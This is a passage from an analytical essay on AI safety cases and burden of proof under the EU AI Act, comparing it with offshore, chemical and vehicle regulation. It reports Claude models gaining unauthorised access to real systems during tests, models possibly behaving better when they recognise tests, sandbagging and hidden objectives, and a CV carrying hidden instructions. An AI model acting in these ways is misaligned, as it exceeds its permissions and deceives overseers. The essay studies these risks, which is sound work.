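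METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, has run into similar trouble. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

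The inability argument is already weaker in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, and an inability argument has to hold without those safeguards. After these incidents, it would be hard to argue that the models could not break into any real system, although the incidents do not show that they could attack a power grid.

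The critic quoted by Mowshowitz says that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. This explanation might support a trustworthiness argument but not an inability argument, because the models gained access regardless of their goals.

### What a control argument has to show

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be dangerous and claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model, or someone using it, tried as hard as possible to cause it. The developer then has skilled testers try to cause the harm despite the safeguards, and reports that they failed. The developer also has to show that nobody can steal the model, since a thief could run it without the safeguards.

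The results of these tests apply to real use only if the testers are at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model and its users will be. If the testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 real attempts of the same kind would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the real attempts are better than the testers', the 1% figure no longer applies. So a control argument still contains an inability claim about getting past the safeguards, and a more capable model weakens that claim too.

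The argument also has to describe the safeguards actually in use. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions another gap, in the company's classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. Testing the safeguards as designed would not have revealed either problem.

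### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low". The 2025 report bases its rating on numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. These three claims correspond roughly to arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control.

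In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

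Their review was fairly light. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is weaker evidence, because they might also have called a riskier set of models safe. But their criticism matters a lot for the next model. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, it will rise as capability does, unless Anthropic finds much better evidence for its safeguards or its training.

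METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research and development but doubted the report's arguments. It objected that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

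In March, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model and agreed that the risk was very low. METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer cannot have evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model, and such evidence can also be incomplete. The fourth cyber incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. It happened in a test rather than in public use, but it shows that people can overlook a serious event for months.

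### Whether behavioural tests can support these claims

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, described an uneasy feeling while reading Anthropic's safety document for Claude 4 Opus. If the model were deceptive, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?"

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) turn this doubt into a general argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Most evidence about AI models comes from watching what they do. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu therefore argue that no such record, however long, can verify that a model has no hidden objective or that it is not deceptive.

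They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent people cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) would be fragile for the first reason. METR saw extensive private data, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions about risk but cannot check them.

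The central argument is correct if the model conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with one would always pass the tests, a pass leaves that chance at 5%. But such a model might make mistakes. If the whole set of tests had a 30% chance of exposing it, a pass would lower the chance of a hidden objective to about 3.6%. If the tests had a 90% chance of exposing it, a pass would lower it to about 0.5%. Tests can therefore be useful evidence without verifying that a model has no hidden objective. However, nobody knows whether the chance of exposure is 0%, 30% or 90%, and running more tests doesn't help much if a model that recognises one test would recognise them all.

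Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as often adequate for bias, robustness and narrow limits on capability, and as sufficient to show that a model *has* an ability. On this view, the hiring company's test of its shortlisting gap is the right kind of evidence. The cyber inability argument is harder to support with such tests, because they can show a limit on dangerous capability only if the model is not sandbagging.

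Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and they want outside evaluators to examine models' internal workings as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical detector trained on a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 100 responses in a million were deceptive, the probes would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, and only about one flag in a hundred would be right. A probe trained on known deception might also miss new kinds. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap by themselves.

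The claim that governance "demands" such proof seems overstated for the EU. Seth and Sankarapu include Article 55 among the rules for which outsiders can only partly check the evidence, but Article 55 does not require a provider to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Their criticism applies better to the code of practice, which requires signatories to judge whether the risk of losing control of a model is acceptable and to justify their conclusion that it is. They also based their view of what evaluators can see on access agreements from 2024 and 2025, and METR's access to Anthropic's data in October 2026 suggests that evaluators' access is changing.

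### Where Annex IV has room for these arguments

A provider could put an inability argument under point 3 of Annex IV, which covers a system's capabilities and the limits of its performance. But the annex treats those limits mainly as possible sources of harm, whereas an inability argument uses them as the reason the model is safe. If the hiring software cannot read foreign degrees, for example, the company has to disclose this as a weakness that might harm applicants.

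Human oversight, under points 2(e) and 3, is the closest match for a control argument. The maker of the emergency-call software relied on dispatchers to catch the software's mistakes, much as a developer relies on safeguards to stop a dangerous model. However, the company only had to consider accidental ranking errors, while a control argument has to hold against a system that is trying to get past its overseers. Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard of accuracy for the explanation they rely on. A coloured map of which words influenced a score might satisfy the Act and still mislead the person reading it.

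Point 2 also covers cybersecurity measures, but under Article 15 these mostly protect the system from tampering by outsiders. A control argument needs some of the same measures to prevent theft. It also needs measures that keep the system from harming others, and the annex has no separate heading for those.

The omission is sensible for most high-risk systems. A provider writes its file around the system's intended purpose, and harm usually comes from the system doing that job badly. The hiring company could never argue that its software is incapable of ranking women unfairly, because the software's job is to rank people. The company doesn't need proxy tasks either, because it can test the ranking directly. If the software can only produce a score, there is little else to contain. Article 9 covers misuse only if it is reasonably foreseeable, which probably excludes using a recruitment tool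 to attack a power grid.

The position changes if the company builds its product on a general-purpose model and lets it read CVs, search the web and send emails to applicants. An applicant might hide instructions to the model in a CV. The company could then use a simple control argument: the part that reads CVs can only return a number from 0 to 100, so it cannot send anyone's data anywhere. It would fit under point 2, next to the description of the design, and an official could check it by looking at what the software connects to. (The hidden instructions might still raise the applicant's score, so the company would need a separate argument about that.)

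The model's maker is partly responsible for assessing whether the model could do something worse with web access and email, because its Model Report has to cover systemic risks. But the maker may have tested the model with different tools, and the hiring company may assume that the maker has addressed the risk. In that case, neither company's documentation would explain why the model is safe with web access and email.

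## Who has to prove safety, to whom and when

If the hiring company and the model's maker each assume the other has dealt with web access and email, someone outside both companies has to spot the gap. The burden of proof has more influence than the form of the documents on whether anyone does so before employers start using the product.

"Burden of proof" covers three questions: who has to produce the evidence, who has to be persuaded, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to produce evidence and persuade the court, and it loses if a reasonable doubt remains. Under the AI Act, the provider produces nearly all the evidence, but for most high-risk systems it only has to satisfy itself that the system complies before selling it. If an authority intervenes later, it isn't entirely clear whether the provider or the authority loses when the evidence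 is inconclusive.

### When the evidence settles nothing

The invented emergency-call software shows how much can depend on this. The company tested it on 1,500 life-threatening calls, with a limit of 1% for calls ranked too low. Suppose that whoever has the burden must reach 95% confidence:

| Misses in 1,500 calls | What the test establishes | If the provider has the burden | If the authority has the burden |
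|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The true rate is below 1% | On sale | On sale |
| 9 to 22 | Neither | Off sale | On sale |
| 23 or more | The true rate is above 1% | Off sale | Off sale |

The company's actual result, 9 misses, falls in the middle row. Software with a true miss rate of 1.2%, which is over the limit, would produce 23 or more misses in only about one test in seven, so an authority with the burden of proof would usually have to leave it on sale. If the provider has the burden, software with a true miss rate of 0.6%, well under the limit, would still fail more than half the time.

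A larger test would narrow the middle row, and the provider is the one who can run it. If the provider has the burden of proof, it has a reason to run a larger test. If the authority has the burden and only the provider's data, the provider does better with a small test. With 150 calls, the authority would need at least five misses, a rate more than three times the limit, to prove that the limit was exceeded.

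How sure anyone should be before release depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *R* be the harm from releasing bad software and *H* the harm from holding back good software. Releasing it does less expected harm when

P(good) × *H* > (1 − P(good)) × *R*, or P(good) > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

If a bad release does 19 times as much harm as a mistaken delay, one should be at least 95% sure that the software is good before releasing it. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, 50% is enough. A strict burden of proof on the provider therefore makes most sense for products that could do far more harm than a delay would.

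### Before the sale

Article 43 prescribes the internal control procedure in Annex VI for everything in Annex III except biometrics, including hiring software and emergency-call software. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, this procedure has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match the file. Annex VI does not require a different person to do the checking, so an engineer could approve a test report that they wrote themselves.

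*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) calls self-certification the dominant model in the Act and notes that legislators chose it despite strong resistance from civil society organisations. A large employer might still demand good reasons before buying the hiring software, but the Act does not require the company selling it to show customers the file.

The procedure in Annex VII is much more demanding, because the provider needs a certificate from a notified body. A company that sells software for finding a face in a crowd may have to follow this procedure. The notified body examines the file and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. If the system does not conform,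 the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, after which the provider needs a reassessment.

Here the provider bears the burden in every sense, because it cannot sell the software until it has persuaded someone else. But it can usually choose which notified body to persuade, and it pays that body for the work. A refused provider could try another body, though the first must tell the others about the refusal. Micklitz and Sartor also point out that Annex VII requires periodic audits but doesn't make clear whether auditors must announce their visits, as they did at PIP, where the warning gave staff time to hide the evidence.

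A market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, also makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessments of some systems it supervises, such as a face-search product built on the same company's general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate these assessments to a notified body, which acts on its behalf.

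Harmonised standards reduce the number of outside checks. Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist for the system requirements, the face-search company would have to use a notified body. Once it can apply them in full, it may choose internal control instead. The presumption of conformity also shifts part of the burden of proof to the authorities. A provider that has followed a standard does not have to show that the standard is good enough, and an authority that thinks it is not has to identify its shortcomings.

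Manufacturers of regulated products can also sometimes avoid an outside assessment. A product's AI counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires such an assessment, but some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid it by applying harmonised standards. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the manufacturer keeps that option if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

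The Commission could change the rule for hiring software without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the rest of Annex III by delegated act. The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Both are hard to judge until providers have used internal control for a while.

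### After the sale

A competent authority can send the provider a reasoned request. The provider must then demonstrate that the system conforms to the requirements (Article 16(k)) and hand over the necessary documents and any logs it controls (Article 21). It must keep the documentation available for ten years after the system is placed on the market or put into service.

The official first needs a reason to ask. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and providers must report serious incidents. An employer that has reason to think the software may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. This last duty is unusually cautious because it applies before anyone has proved that the risk exists.

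These triggers work better for injuries than for discrimination. If an ambulance arrives late, the hospital may notice. A rejected job applicant sees only her own result, so she is unlikely to discover that the software ranks women too low. According to Micklitz and Sartor, information about risks mostly stays with the companies until an authority asks for it or a serious incident occurs. Authorities can also make unannounced inspections, which Micklitz and Sartor consider very important for effective control.

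Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system. The restriction or ban counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.

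If the evidence is inconclusive, I think the provider loses, though this is not certain. Article 16(k) requires the provider to demonstrate conformity, so failing to do so is itself a breach, and the authority could act on that without proving that the software is unfair. The requirement would add little if a provider could answer a request with inconclusive evidence. However, Article 79 refers to an authority that "finds" a breach, which suggests that the authority loses.

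Even on that reading, the provider has to demonstrate only conformity. With 9 misses, the emergency-call company would lose if its own threshold required 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 1%, but not if it required only a measured rate below 1%. In the second case, the authority could object that the threshold was unsuitable. It could also use Article 82 against a compliant system, but then the authority itself would have to find the risk.

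### Oil platforms

Offshore operators in Britain have to persuade a regulator in advance that their operations are safe. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define a "current safety case" as one that the competent authority (the Health and Safety Executive and the Secretary of State, acting jointly) has accepted. Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* adds that a material change to a safety case can take effect only after the authority has accepted the revision.

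The British rules also provide for independent verifiers, who must be competent and must not examine anything they have been responsible for. Annex VI seems to allow an engineer to approve her own test report, but under the British rules she could not be its independent verifier.

The EU has required prior acceptance for offshore operations for more than a decade. *Directive 2013/30/EU* (2013) requires the operator of a production platform to write a "report on major hazards", which must describe how the operator took into account the authority's earlier comments on the design. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2011)688* (2011) include in the report's contents a demonstration that the operator has identified all the major hazards and that its controls reduce the risk of a major accident to an acceptable level, which is effectively the conclusion of a safety case.

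Article 6(5) of the directive prohibits operations from starting or continuing until the authority has accepted the report. If the authority needs more information, the operator has to supply it and make any necessary changes. The platform therefore stays idle while the authority has doubts or has not replied. By contrast, the company may sell the hiring software even if no authority has reviewed it.

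The European Union defines acceptance as a written statement that the report meets the directive's requirements if the operator implements it as set out. Formally, this is a finding of compliance, much like a notified body's certificate. But one requirement is that the residual risks of major accidents are acceptable, and the directive defines a risk as acceptable once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate, the test that British regulators also use. The AI Act has no such definition. If it did, the hiring company would at least know how to argue that it had narrowed its gap far enough.

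Acceptance does not transfer responsibility for the hazards to the authority. The directive requires the authority to be independent of the officials who promote oil production, license it or collect the revenue, though countries with fewer than six staffed installations may organise this differently. Governments must give the authority adequate staff and money, and may recover its costs from the industry.

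### Chemical plants and driverless cars

EU law on chemical plants, the Seveso III directive of 2012, falls between the offshore rules and the AI Act. The operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances must send the authority a safety report demonstrating that it has identified the major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures. The authority must examine the report and tell the operator its conclusions before a new site starts operating. The directive does not make formal acceptance of the report a condition for starting, but it requires governments to prohibit operation if the operator's measures are seriously deficient. National permit rules may be stricter.

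Seveso therefore guarantees that someone outside the company reads the report, but a mediocre report does not necessarily stop the plant from operating. The directive also requires the operator to be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. This resembles Article 16(k) of the AI Act, except that under Seveso the authority has already seen the operator's argument.

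Fully automated vehicles need approval under the Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, and the manufacturer has to satisfy a national type-approval authority that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk. The authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as the hiring company does, but has to defend them to the authority, which can refuse approval.

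The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. To support that with 95% confidence from driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years. The manufacturer therefore has to combine road tests with simulations, track tests and analysis, and explain why the combined evidence is enough. Since most of the AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles, EU law requires a fuller argument for a robotaxi than for the software that ranks emergency calls.

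### The case for shifting the burden

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose a similar reversal, which they call "unlawfulness by default", for some high-risk AI in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Before using or selling a system, a developer would have to show that it is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purposes and legal basis are legitimate. This suits the hiring software particularly well, because rejected applicants can seldom gather the evidence themselves.

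In *Affirmative Safety*, Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal for AI that could threaten global security. Developers would have to show that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Having a regulator set the thresholds would fix one weakness of the EU's code of practice, which leaves that decision to the developer.

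Both proposals rest partly on the fact that the developer knows the most about its system and can most easily find out more. A company that has to persuade a regulator before release also has a strong incentive to answer questions quickly. After release, it earns money while the discussion continues, and its customers may already depend on the product.

### The case against

Prior approval needs qualified reviewers, who are scarce. An authority that receives 100 files a year but can review only 80 would have a backlog of 100 files after five years, and a new applicant would wait 15 months. Micklitz and Sartor suggest that authorities use AI to help with checking. This might shorten the queue, but the AI itself would also need to be checked.

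Delay can hurt people. If the emergency-call software would cut the number of callers who wait too long from 40 a year to 10, a 15-month delay would mean about 38 more callers waiting too long in that one region. The authority would be blamed for approving software that failed, but probably not for those long waits, so officials may be more cautious than the public interest requires.

Requiring approval also favours established companies. If approval costs €200,000, a company with 10,000 customers pays €20 per customer, while one with 100 pays €2,000 per customer. The exemption for models already on the market would add to this advantage, since an old product could stay on sale while a better one waited for approval.

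A provider cannot prove that its software will never discriminate, so a rule that required this would amount to a ban. Safety rules can ask for something more achievable. Offshore operators, for example, have to show that reducing the risk of an explosion further would be grossly disproportionate, which is an ordinary claim about measures and costs. This largely answers the objection that nobody can prove a negative. The objection is more serious for frontier models, because a developer may be unable to give a credible estimate of the risk at all. Wasil and colleagues would make the developer wait in that case. Whether this is right depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, and people disagree about that far more for frontier models than for oil platforms.

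Approval can also reassure people who should be worried, as it probably did with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case.

These objections are strongest against requiring approval for every system. An authority could instead approve only the riskiest uses, or companies could submit their files and start selling unless the authority objected within a fixed time. The Act already has a similar deadline in Article 46. For exceptional reasons such as protecting life, an authority can let a provider sell a system before the conformity assessment is finished, and that decision stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within 15 days. But a deadline doesn't help if the authority is too busy to read the files.

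### Form and approval are separate choices

People who want safety cases often want prior approval as well, but either is possible without the other:

| | The company approves it | An outsider has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Hiring software under Annex VI | Face-search software under Annex VII |
| Safety case or similar argument | OpenAI's safety cases for training | Offshore safety cases and reports on major hazards |

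A Model Report under the code of practice belongs in the lower left cell because the AI Office receives it but does not have to approve it. Locherer and colleagues propose moving from the upper right cell to the lower right. Their assurance argument would help a notified body assess an AI safety component but would not change the body's power to refuse.

If the hiring company had to write a safety case but could approve it alone, its reasoning would be easier to check, but possibly nobody would check it. If it instead needed a notified body to approve its ordinary file, a good assessor could ask why the limit is 3 points and whether the managers' ratings are fair, and the company would have to supply much of the missing argument in its replies. A poor assessor would tick off the nine points of Annex IV and issue the certificate, though a safety case would give that assessor less excuse for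 not asking those questions.
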